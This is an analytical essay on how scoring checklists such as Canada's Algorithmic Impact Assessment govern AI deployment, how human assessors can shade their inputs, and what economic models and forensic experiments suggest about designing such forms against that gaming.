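# Scoring checklists for AI deployment decisions and the gaming of their inputs

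## How a scoring checklist turns answers into a deployment decision

A scoring checklist is a fixed set of questions with a stated rule for turning the answers into a score, a risk level or a pass. Banks, courts, child protection agencies and schools have long used them. Governments and companies now also use them to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be deployed, and with what safeguards. The appeal is consistency, because two officials who apply the same questions and arithmetic to the same case should reach the same decision. An outsider should also be able to see how they reached it.

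The score depends on the answers, and the person who supplies them often works for the organisation that wants to deploy the system. An official who would once have approved a project on her own authority can instead enter "moderate" where a colleague would have entered "high", and the approval then follows from the total. A fixed form may therefore move discretion into the answers, where it is harder to see, rather than remove it.

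### The parts of a form, and what counts as gaming

Each question on a checklist is an item, and an input is the answer, measurement or piece of evidence entered for it. The assessor is the person or team that supplies the inputs. Each answer has a weight, which is the number of points it adds to or subtracts from the total. Cut-offs are the totals at which the required decision or safeguard changes. An override is an open, recorded departure from the decision that the score indicates. For example, a manager might record that a project scored as low risk but that she will treat it as high risk.

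Discretion is the freedom to reach different decisions on the same facts without breaking the rules. A scoring checklist leaves no discretion at the final step, because the same answers always produce the same level, but it may leave a good deal at earlier steps. Displaced discretion is discretion that a rule removes at one stage of a decision and that reappears at another.

Assessors use discretion when they fill in a checklist, but they are gaming it only when they choose inputs to obtain a preferred score rather than to describe the case accurately. Suppose an item asks how badly a decision could affect a client's health, with four possible answers from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and the true answer is "high". An assessor who misreads the medical evidence and enters "moderate" has made an honest error. Another assessor finds the evidence ambiguous, knows that "high" would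 mean months of extra work, and comes to feel that "moderate" is the fairer description. This is motivated judgement, which means leaning toward a preferred answer without intending to mislead. A third assessor, who believes the effect is high but enters "moderate" to bring the project under a cut-off, is gaming the form.

Honest error, motivated judgement and gaming look identical on a completed form. Over many cases, honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, unless the wording of the item misleads, while motivated judgement and gaming both lean toward the convenient side. One sign of a lean is bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a cut-off. However, reviewers cannot tell from bunching whether an assessor is self-deceiving or dishonest, and bunching also occurs when teams build real safeguards in order to get past a cut-off. Those teams have entered true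 answers and done what the form's designers presumably hoped for.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a useful example because the government publishes its questions, weights and scoring rule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat is the central agency that writes management rules for other federal departments. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete the assessment and release the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision, such as a ruling on a benefit, a permit or entry to Canada. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme that will use the system, or another person named by the head of the department, is responsible for completing the form,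 so the inputs come from the same programme that will use the system.

The 28 May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (measures to manage that risk).

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
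| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

In the Government of Canada's public code for the tool, each answer's label ends in its weight, so a "Yes" labelled "item1-3" adds three points.

The tool adds the risk answers together into a raw impact score, which measures inherent risk, the risk before safeguards are counted. It adds the mitigation answers separately. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool takes 15% off the raw score to get the current score; otherwise, the current score equals the raw score. The current score as a percentage of 169 then places the project at one of four impact levels: Level I (hardly any effect on people) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50%, Level III (high) from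 51 to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%.

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department that handles federal pay, used an older version of the tool to score an AI assistant for its backlog of pay cases. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* lists a raw score of 54 and, after the deduction, a current score of 46. The tool evidently rounds, since 85% of 54 is 45.9.

Two features of this rule affect how it could be manipulated. Mitigation points have no effect until they reach 80% of the 77 available, or 61.6, so a department with 61 points gets the same result as a department with none, and points above 62 have no further effect. Risk points add up across areas, so a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. A system with the worst possible answer to every question about impact, and no points anywhere else, would score 52 out of 169, or 30.8%, which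 is Level II. No real system would look like that, but the example shows how much the level depends on questions other than how badly the decisions could hurt people.

### What one point can buy

Suppose a department wants to automate decisions on a housing benefit. Its risk answers score 95 of 169 points, or 56.2%, which puts the project at Level III. The project stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 the tool deducts 15% from the risk score, which lowers it to 80.75, or 47.8%, and moves the project to Level II.

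An appendix to the directive sets requirements by level, and so determines which ones the department avoids. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. In its draft of the revised text, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), Levels II and III differ in four ways.

| Requirement | Level II | Level III |
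|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The system may decide without direct human involvement; people take part in quality assurance and can override it | A human must make the final decision |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | Also its technical aspects, with recurring sessions |
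| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | The notice must also direct clients to a published explanation of the system |

Both levels require at least one outside expert to review the project, an analysis of effects on different population groups, and an explanation to any client the department refuses. In the 2023 text of the directive, the requirements for a human final decision and the deputy head's approval also begin at Level III, so the gap is not unique to the draft.

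The 62nd mitigation point therefore lowered the risk score by 14.25 points. It also removed the requirements for a human to decide every housing claim and for the department's head to sign off. To reach Level II by changing only the risk answers, the assessor would have had to cut ten or eleven points from the raw score (the published ranges don't make clear which level 50.3% falls in). The raw score is still 95, and the only change in the risk to claimants comes from one more safeguard.

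That safeguard may be real. The mitigation questions cover measures such as a log of overrides, a channel for user feedback and a record of model changes, but none of these seems able to replace a human decision. Some mitigation questions also concern measures that every project needs anyway. The form has mitigation questions on outcome monitoring and client recourse, for example, and the Secretariat lists both among its baseline requirements.

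By the same arithmetic, the deduction moves a project from Level II to Level I when the raw score is between 44 and 49, from Level III to Level II between 86 and 99, and from Level IV to Level III between 128 and 149. These ranges cover about a quarter of all possible raw scores. Elsewhere the deduction changes the score but not the requirements. An assessor is therefore tempted to seek the deduction mainly when the project is in one of these ranges, and an assessor who knows the weights also knows whether it is.

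### When the answer is unknown

The Secretariat tells assessors to answer every question and, if they do not know an answer, to "select the lowest score option for the question". This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that cannot tell whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. But on risk questions the lowest score means the least risk, so a danger that nobody has looked into scores the same as one that the department has investigated and ruled out.

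One answer can change a project's level. On the older form that PSPC used, a department received three points if its clients were particularly vulnerable and none if they were not. If that item carries the same weight in the current form, a project that scores 87 with a truthful "yes" is at 51.5%, which is Level III. If the team has never studied who its clients are and follows the instruction, the project scores 84, or 49.7%, and is at Level II, even though the team answered every question honestly.

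Under this rule, an assessor who wants a low score can never gain by investigating a risk. Finding the risk raises the score, and finding nothing leaves it unchanged, because the rule already scores an unknown risk as if it were absent. The departments that know least about their own systems therefore benefit most. Scoring an unknown risk as the worst case would give the same assessor a reason to investigate.

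The instruction may have a sensible motive. Departments first complete the form at the beginning of the design phase, when much is unknown, and a worst-case rule would put many early projects at Level III or IV for lack of information. A second assessment before production should then fill the gaps. Some questions also allow a more honest answer. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists an "Unsure" option, with a box for the reason, for whether the training data represent the clients and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. Readers of the published assessment can query an "Unsure", but they can't tell when a lowest-score answer means that nobody checked.

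### Where discretion can enter

Adding up points is only one way to build such a form. On a risk matrix, the design of Australia's federal AI form, the assessor rates how likely and how severe a harm is and reads the risk level off a grid. A capability threshold, which leading AI developers use, is a level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards, so everything turns on whether tests show that a model has reached it. Whatever the design, discretion can enter in six places:

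- the decision whether the system is in scope
- the answers to the items
- the choice of evidence behind the answers
- the time at which someone fills in the form
- the setting of the weights and cut-offs
- overrides

A department checks whether a system is in scope before scoring it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five tests: a department covered by the directive must use the system; the system must date from after 1 April 2020 or have been significantly modified since; it must contribute to an administrative decision; it must replace or assist judgement; and it must be in production or moving towards it. Several of these tests are open to argument. Systems that sort applications by machine-defined criteria or recommend a course of action to an officer are in scope. Systems that sort applications by rules in legislation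 that need no judgement to interpret are not, nor are chatbots that direct the public to government websites. Retraining the model of a system that predates the directive does not bring it into scope if the retraining "does not significantly impact" its analytical capabilities, and the department makes the first judgement of what is significant.

European law gives providers similar discretion. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act may let a provider exempt its own system from the high-risk class, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption is meant to be narrow, and adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough to qualify, but the provider still decides first. Discretion over scope is also the hardest kind for an outsider to contest, because a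 system that never enters the process has no score or published answers to dispute.

Once a system is in scope, some items on the Canadian form leave much more room for judgment than others. The security classification of the input data is a matter of record. But seven items call for a rating of the system's impact on areas such as rights and freedoms, dignity and privacy, health, and economic interests, with the same four answers from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Another is a yes-or-no question about whether the algorithm will be difficult to interpret or explain, with no standard for what counts as difficult. The form does require written reasons for the impact ratings, which a critic can challenge.

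The checklist also gives reviewers something to check. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), outside experts compare the answers with the available information to confirm the impact level, and they should not continue until the department has addressed any discrepancies. The department selects these experts but must manage their conflicts of interest. Peer review begins only at Level II, so if an answer lowers a project to Level I, no peer reviewer checks that answer.

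Two assessors can agree on what an item means and still answer it differently because they have looked at different evidence. A team's answer about whether the training data represent the clients depends on which population it compares the data with. Its answer about whether the system performs worse for some groups depends on which groups it tests and how many people it includes from each. The Secretariat expects departments to have documentary evidence ready on request, so departments choose much of this evidence before any outsider sees a file.

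At the design phase, most mitigation questions are about intentions, such as whether the audit trail will capture every decision and whether the department will consult the clients whom the system affects most. Before production, the same questions are about what the department has done. PSPC's pay assistant was still in the design phase when it received its 15% deduction, so on that version of the form, the deduction was based on promises. The later assessment should correct for any promises the department failed to keep, but by then the department has built the system and planned its staffing around the earlier level.

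An assessor can also fill in the form many times. Version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the version PSPC used, displays the current score and impact level, keeps the answers only on the user's computer, and comes with an invitation to use it as often as necessary. Its designers wanted the scoring to be visible. In the 2018 proposal *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Corriveau hoped that teams would see exactly where they accrued risk and where they could reduce it. A team can use the display to find a missing safeguard or a more convenient answer, and the steps at the keyboard are the same. Only the final version has to go on the public record, and the discarded drafts stay with the department.

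The officials who design the checklist exercise discretion, as assessors do. They decided that questions about data could add up to 55 points, questions about impact could add up to 52, and the type of decision was worth at most 8. Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, called scoring the team's greatest challenge and admitted that neither of the two scoring systems they had developed was optimal. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, interviewed two members of the responsible team, who explained that the Secretariat sets the points for a question by judging its significance relative to the other questions. Officials have since revised the scheme. An earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation, so the totals used to calculate the percentages have changed too.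 Using judgement here is not improper, because someone has to set the weights and cut-offs, and judgement that a central agency exercises once, in public, is easier to examine than judgement that each department exercises on each project. However, readers cannot see that judgement in a figure such as 47.8%.

An override, meaning a departure from the score on the form, is the only step where discretion is supposed to be visible. (The directive also covers cases in which an officer overrides an automated system's decision about a client.) Canada's form has no override for the impact level, so a department can change its level only by completing a new assessment with updated information. To seek an exception from a particular requirement, it must write a rationale, get approval from the assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer, and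 apply to a government-wide review board. A department can adopt stricter safeguards than its level demands. But an official who thinks the level is too high can either make that case in writing to the board or reopen the questionnaire and reconsider an answer.

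## What formal models predict when the assessor supplies the inputs

Whether an official reopens the questionnaire to reconsider an answer depends partly on what she would gain and lose by lowering the score. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this trade-off for decades, usually for borrowers, job applicants or employees. A very simple model can show when an assessor who cares only about these gains and losses will slightly distort an answer, and which designs give her the least reason to do so.

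### A cut-off at 50

Suppose every system has a true risk score, which the assessor knows, and passes if she reports a score of 50 or less. She gains 20 units from a pass, perhaps in time saved or goodwill from her superiors. She loses 3 units for each point by which she understates the score, whether from the effort of justifying it, fear of discovery or dislike of lying.

If the true score is 54, she has to remove four points to reach the cut-off. She loses 12 by doing so and gains 20, so she reports 50. She does not report 49, because removing another point would lose her 3 more and gain her nothing. If the true score is 58, removing eight points would lose her 24, which is more than the 20 she would gain, so she reports the truth. She breaks even at 20 ÷ 3, or 6.67 points, so she records every system up to 6.67 points above the cut-off as exactly 50. The record then shows pure bunching,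 with many cases at 50 and none just above it.

If there is also a 10% chance that an auditor checks the file, finds any understatement and imposes a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 10, however small the lie. This reduces the benefit of understatement from 20 units to 10 and shrinks the range to 3.33 points. (If the auditor also cancelled the pass, the range would be 2.67.) A 20% chance of an audit would stop the understatement altogether, at least for an assessor who treats a one-in-five chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 20.

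| Rule | True scores that she reports as 50 |
|---|---|
| Cut-off, passing worth 20 | 50 to 56.67 |
| Cut-off, passing worth 20, with the 10% audit | 50 to 53.33 |
| Cut-off, passing worth 40 | 50 to 63.33 |
| Cut-off, passing worth 40, with the 10% audit | 50 to 60 |
| No cut-off, requirements rise by 1 unit per point | Only 50 itself |

The same audit removes half of the range when passing is worth 20 but only a quarter when it is worth 40. An agency that attaches heavier requirements to a cut-off therefore needs more audits to achieve the same reduction.

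The last row of the table replaces the cut-off with a slope. Each extra point of risk adds 1 unit of work, such as a slightly larger sample of decisions to review. An assessor who understates the risk by a point now saves 1 unit but loses 3, so understating leaves them worse off at any score. The requirements need not be lighter overall, since they still add 20 units between scores of 50 and 70, but no single point adds all 20. The slope has to stay below 3. If the agency spread the 20 units over only six points, each point would add 3.33 units and assessors would again gain by lying. Many requirements are also hard to grade this way. For example, a deputy head either signs off on a system or does not.

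Real forms have many items, and some answers are easier to shade than others. Suppose the assessor can use up to 20 units on shading, and each point takes 5 units on items that a reviewer can check against documents. She can then understate the score by 4 points. If the form also has a 4-point item on whether the algorithm is difficult to explain, and shading it takes only 1 unit per point, she uses 4 units to take all 4 points there and the other 16 to take 3.2 points elsewhere, so the range grows to 7.2 points. She always shades the easier item first, so if her system is only three points over the cut-off, all of the distortion is in that one answer.

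The models predict that scores will bunch on the favourable side of a cut-off, that distortion will be greatest on the items that are hardest to verify, and that both will increase when more depends on the cut-off. Researchers can test these predictions on records. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) found the second pattern among experienced loan officers, who inflated the parts of a credit rating that reviewers were least likely to correct.

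### What happens when the reader expects a lie

The cost of 3 units per point is a simple version of the lying costs in Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008). In Kartik's model, a sender knows a fact about herself, a number between 0 and 1, and reports it to a receiver, who then makes a decision. The sender wants the receiver to believe the number is higher than it is, and bigger lies cost her more. These costs include possible audit penalties, the effort of falsifying information and an aversion to lying.

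In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts the claims. The receiver is therefore not systematically deceived, but senders keep exaggerating because a truthful claim would be discounted too. Since the scale has a maximum, senders near the top all claim it, and the receiver cannot fully tell them apart. As lying hurts senders more, they exaggerate less and fewer of them claim the maximum.

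This result assumes that the receiver understands the sender's incentives and is free to act on that understanding. A scoring checklist removes that freedom by binding officials to the reported score, which prevents them from favouring a project but also from discounting its claims. An official who reads a reported 50 and suspects the true score is 55 must still apply the requirements for 50, unless a reviewer gets the answer changed.

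Kartik also assumes that the cost of lying rises faster than the size of the lie, so that a very small lie costs almost nothing. Suppose that understating by *d* points costs 0.45 × *d*². A lie of 6.67 points still costs 20, so the cut-off at 50 produces the same range as before. But under the sloping rule, the assessor now gains by understating her score by about 1.1 points, where a further fraction of a point would cost as much as it saves. Every score is then about a point too low, and a reader who knows this can correct for it.

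### Moving the cut-off to allow for shading

A designer who expects assessors to shade their inputs could build a correction into the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies this as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and may alter his case at a cost. The Contestant gains 2 if he is accepted rather than rejected, so he alters his case only if the cost is less than 2. The Jury wants to judge the case correctly as it was before any alteration.

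In the worked model, the Jury lowers the cut-off to 43.33. Assessors then shade true scores between 43.33 and 50 down to 43.33, so exactly the right systems pass. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy when the costs have a convenient form, such as when a change costs only the price of the extra things someone has to buy. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. Their method also beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when their estimates of the spammers' costs were quite inaccurate.

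Their idea of gaming includes more than entering false answers. In their example, a school favours applicants from homes with many books, so parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The count of books is accurate, but it is no longer much evidence about the child.

Under the corrected cut-off, a system with a true score of 48 deserves to pass but does so only if its assessor understates the score by 4.67 points, at a cost of 14. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the expected cost to those who truly qualify the "social burden", and studies the tension between that burden and the institution's accuracy. On a deployment checklist, the burden would fall on the most scrupulous departments.

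### When some assessors shade more than others

The correction to 43.33 works only because every assessor loses the same 3 units per point of understatement. Suppose instead that one assessor loses 2 units per point and another loses 10. With the cut-off back at 50, the first will understate by up to 10 points and the second by up to 2. A system at 58 then passes if the first assessor scores it, while a safer system at 53 fails if the second does. No single cut-off is right for both, since the first assessor would need one at 40 and the second one at 48.

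On a continuous scale, understating risk can change the ranking of two systems if their assessors understate it by different amounts. If the true risk scores are 60 and 55 and both assessors understate them by five points, the reports are 55 and 50. The ranking is unchanged, and anyone who knows the size of the understatement can recover the true scores. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) reaches the same result for scores that combine several features. People distort each feature in proportion to their ability to distort it, so if everyone has the same ability, everyone distorts by the same amount. But if the first assessor in the earlier example understates by eight points and the second by one, the reports are 52 and 54, and the riskier system looks safer.

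*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the general theory. A person's "natural action" is what she would do with nothing at stake, and her "gaming ability" is how easily she can push that action upward. Frankel and Kartik's slides for *Improving Information* include skill at manipulation, private gain from a better result and willingness to cheat in gaming ability. An observer sees only the combined result of natural action and gaming ability. As the stakes rise, that result reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

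A follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, examines how much weight a decision-maker should put on the report. In its numerical illustration, honest data justify a weight of 1, so a one-point difference in reports predicts a one-point difference in truth. Once people start gaming, the decision-maker re-estimates the weight and settles at 0.7, the weight justified by the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that she would decide more accurately with a lower weight, say 0.6, even though the data generated under 0.6 would seem to justify about 0.75. By itself, a small departure from the best-fitting weight reduces accuracy very little, and the weaker incentive to game makes everyone's reports more informative.

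If true values have a variance of 1 and gaming ability varies independently of them, by just enough to produce the weight of 0.7, the formula gives an average squared error of about 0.87 at a weight of 1, 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.6. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the weight to 0.7 to account for gaming. Lowering it further to 0.6 helps less, and it requires officials to keep using a weight that looks too low in their own data. The model counts all manipulation as waste, so it does not apply to a team that lowers its score by building a real safeguard.

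Higher stakes can make a score more informative. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, compared similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as an admission exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes version, as one would expect if wealthier students prepared more, but the scores predicted college performance better. Something similar could happen with checklists if the departments that work hardest on their forms also run their systems best. There is less reason to expect this, though, because an assessor can lower a risk rating without learning anything about the system.

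### True answers and neglected work

Points can also distort behaviour when every answer is true. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker who divides her attention among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure well. The strain on her depends on the total attention she gives, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

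Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may have no bonus, even when the employer can measure part of the job well. More generally, the reward for a measured task should shrink as the competing tasks become harder to measure. The model assumes that the worker dislikes risk, that her pay rises linearly with measured performance and that the tasks compete for her attention. A fixed wage makes sense only if she will do some useful work without a bonus.

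A team with 60 mitigation points on Canada's form and two weeks left has good reason to document two more listed measures, but the form gives it no reason to investigate a hazard that no item mentions. The model suggests that an agency can either make less depend on the score or divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For a checklist, that might mean having a separate team, whose standing does not depend on the score, look for whatever the form leaves out.

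### Whether to publish the weights

Canada publishes its scoring weights, so both assessors and critics can work out which answers are worth changing. If the scoring rule had been secret, nobody outside government could have shown that 61 mitigation points have the same effect as none.

Jeremy Bentham made the case for secrecy as early as 1830, arguing that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model this idea with two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier for her. If the employer announces fixed weights, she concentrates on the easier task. If the employer instead announces two sets of weights and picks one at random, a risk-averse worker spreads her effort across both tasks to protect herself, but she also wants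 more pay for bearing the risk.

Fixed, public weights are still better if the worker has no private knowledge of this kind, if she hardly minds risk, or if the employer does not much care about balance between the tasks. Random weights are better in some other settings, for instance when the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks. The procedure can be public in either case, since the employer hides only the result of the draw, which is much less than hiding the scoring rule.

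A similar lottery would change the worked model even for an assessor who is indifferent to risk. Suppose a coin toss decides, after she files her form, whether the cut-off is 45 or 50. A report of 50 now gives her only half a chance of passing, worth 10, so she lowers her true score to 50 only if it is 53.33 or below. But she also starts to lower scores between 45 and 48.33 to 45. The true scores she misreports still span 6.67 points in total, but her average lie is half as large. For a public authority, the drawback is that two departments with the same score could face different requirements, which the form was supposed to prevent.

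Full secrecy is harder to keep. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can infer the rule from its results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study what happens when people act on such inferences. They define the "price of opacity" as the decision-maker's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus the error rate when they know it. Even a good guess can raise the error rate a lot, because people alter their cases just enough to pass where they think the line is, and a slight misjudgement leaves all of them on the wrong side.

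In the worked model, suppose the designer who lowered the cut-off to 43.33 to allow for shading keeps it secret, and assessors believe it is 44.33. They shade their scores down to 44.33, which is above the real cut-off, so every one of those systems fails. All systems with true scores between 43.33 and 50 should have passed, so a one-point mistake produces wrong decisions across 6.67 points. Ghalme and colleagues also find cases where opacity lowers the error, and the problem goes away if the decision-maker can anticipate what people will guess. In their experiments with loan data, opacity disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from.

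Publishing a scoring rule can even improve behaviour. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that hires on two features, one that makes people more productive and one that only correlates with talent and takes almost no effort to fake. When the firm publishes its rule, everyone fakes the second feature and it stops being useful, so talented applicants have to invest more in the productive feature to stand out. Under a broad set of conditions the firm gains, often leaving applicants worse off. The argument depends on at least one scored feature being worth having, so it applies much better to a checklist item that rewards a working appeals channel than to one that asks the assessor to rate harm as "moderate" or "high".

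The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that blanket warnings about gaming are overblown. Whether disclosure leads to gaming depends on how closely the scored factors track what ought to decide the case, how easily people can alter them, and whether the alterations lead to wrong decisions. In a 2026 article, they add that decision-makers have interests of their own, and that claims about gaming can hide bias or poor design. They propose disclosure in stages, in part, or to selected audiences as alternatives to full publication and full secrecy.

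Their reassurance about gaming applies only partly to deployment checklists. They have in mind people such as loan applicants, who would have to change something about their lives to change their scores. An assessor can change an impact rating just by entering a different one. But keeping the weights secret would protect a checklist least against the departments it is meant to constrain. Departments that file many forms and talk to one another would gradually learn which answers matter, while the public would not. An agency that publishes the weights and keeps secret only which files it will audit loses little protection and still allows outside scrutiny.

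### What the models leave out

In nearly all of these models, people know the truth about their own case, but assessors often don't. An assessor whose honest estimates can be off by five points in either direction will sometimes report 48 for a system whose true score is 53. An auditor who punishes every such gap will punish honest errors as well as lies. The assessor may also respond by spending time on defensible paperwork instead of learning more about the system.

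Motivated judgement fits the models even less well. An assessor who has talked herself into "moderate" believes her answer, so she feels no guilt and does not fear an audit. The cost of 3 units per point might then be closer to 1, which would widen the range from 6.67 points to 20, and a larger penalty would barely narrow it. Clearer wording or a second opinion would probably narrow it more, but the worked model includes neither.

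The models also don't account for an assessor who thinks the form is wrong. They treat the true score as the right basis for the decision, so any departure from it counts as a loss. A manager who is sure that the questionnaire exaggerates the danger of a simple sorting tool may adjust her answers to reach the level she thinks it deserves. A cautious colleague may overstate a risk so that a human has to make the final decision. Canada's form can place even a system with the worst possible impact answers at Level II. An assessor who exaggerated her other answers to raise such a system to Level III would be gaming the form, but many of the people affected by the system would welcome the change.

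## Experiments on whether structured scoring is consistent and impartial

A checklist may lead to better decisions than the unaided judgement it replaces, even if some assessors distort their answers. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for fixed rules in 1954, arguing that anyone who predicts human behaviour should combine the facts with a formula rather than by intuition. A formula always gives the same result for the same facts, which an expert may weigh differently in the morning and the afternoon.

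Later reviews largely supported him. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) covered 136 studies that compared the two methods and found that the formal one was almost always at least as accurate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that fixed rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

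These comparisons test ways of combining data. The expert and the formula both start from a given set of data, which might include test results, a life history and an interviewer's ratings. The ratings are judgements, but they are fixed before the comparison starts, so it can't show whether the interviewer would have rated people differently if she had known the formula and wanted a particular result.

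Researchers who study scoring rules check a rule's predictions against what later happened, such as whether a patient relapsed. Another reason for caution about AI forms is that Canada's, whose weights rest on officials' judgement, can't be tested this way until someone records what harm the systems at each level go on to cause.

### Opposing sides score the same offenders

American courts are a good place to study assessors hired by one side of a dispute. Laws in twenty states allow some sexual offenders to be confined after their sentences end if experts consider them likely to offend again. The prosecution and defence can each hire a psychologist, and the two often score the same offender on the same instruments. In real cases, the scores tend to favour the side that hired the psychologist. But lawyers choose their experts, so prosecutors may simply hire people who already see offenders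 as dangerous. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that only a true experiment can separate this selection from "adversarial allegiance", the pull towards the side that hired the expert.

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders from their case files. The experts first received two days of free training on the instruments, about as much as practitioners usually get. When they returned some weeks later, a lawyer working with the researchers met them for about 15 minutes and hinted at more paid work. He told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He told the defence group, for example, that the data show not every sex offender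 poses a high risk (Association for Psychological Science, *Predicting Sexual Crime*).

All the experts scored the same three real cases, and some scored a fourth. Each expert used two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items worth up to two points each, many of which require an opinion about character, such as whether the offender is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of another sexual offence, has ten items. Most are facts that an assessor can look up, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions.

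For the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. A score of 30 is the usual threshold for high psychopathy, so a six-point gap can put the same man on either side of it.

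The largest effect size was *d* = 0.85, so the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no allegiance effect.

The gap was smaller on the Static-99R. It reached statistical significance in only one of the four cases, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a post on an advocacy group's blog. The prosecution's score still exceeded the defence's by more than two standard errors in 18 to 20% of pairs. The smaller gap fits the formal models' prediction about items that are hard to verify, but the two instruments differ in length, subject and scale as well as in how much judgement they require. Varying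 the wording of items on a single instrument would have been a cleaner test.

Because the experts were randomly assigned to a side, the experiment shows that the hiring side changed the scores. It can't show whether the experts did this knowingly. Afterwards, the researchers sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. Public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. These answers seem more like motivated judgement than gaming, although an expert who had deliberately skewed a score would be unlikely to admit it. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Murrie also stresses, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that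 some experts showed no bias.

An assessor who fills in a deployment form usually has a closer tie to one side than these experts had after a 15-minute talk. She may have worked with the project team for years, and her superiors may want the system launched. But a department that publishes its answers gives outsiders a chance to object, and no outsiders were going to review the experts' forms. The effect could therefore be much larger or smaller in deployment assessments. The contrast between items that require judgment and items that can be counted seems likeliest to carry over, since rating a system's effect on people's dignity is more like rating charm than counting convictions.

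### Choosing the comparison and the evidence

Experts who agree on a Static-99R score can still disagree about the reoffending rate it corresponds to, because the rate depends on which group of past offenders they use for comparison. The instrument's developers offer four groups and ask experts to pick the one that best matches the offender, a choice the developers admit takes professional judgement.

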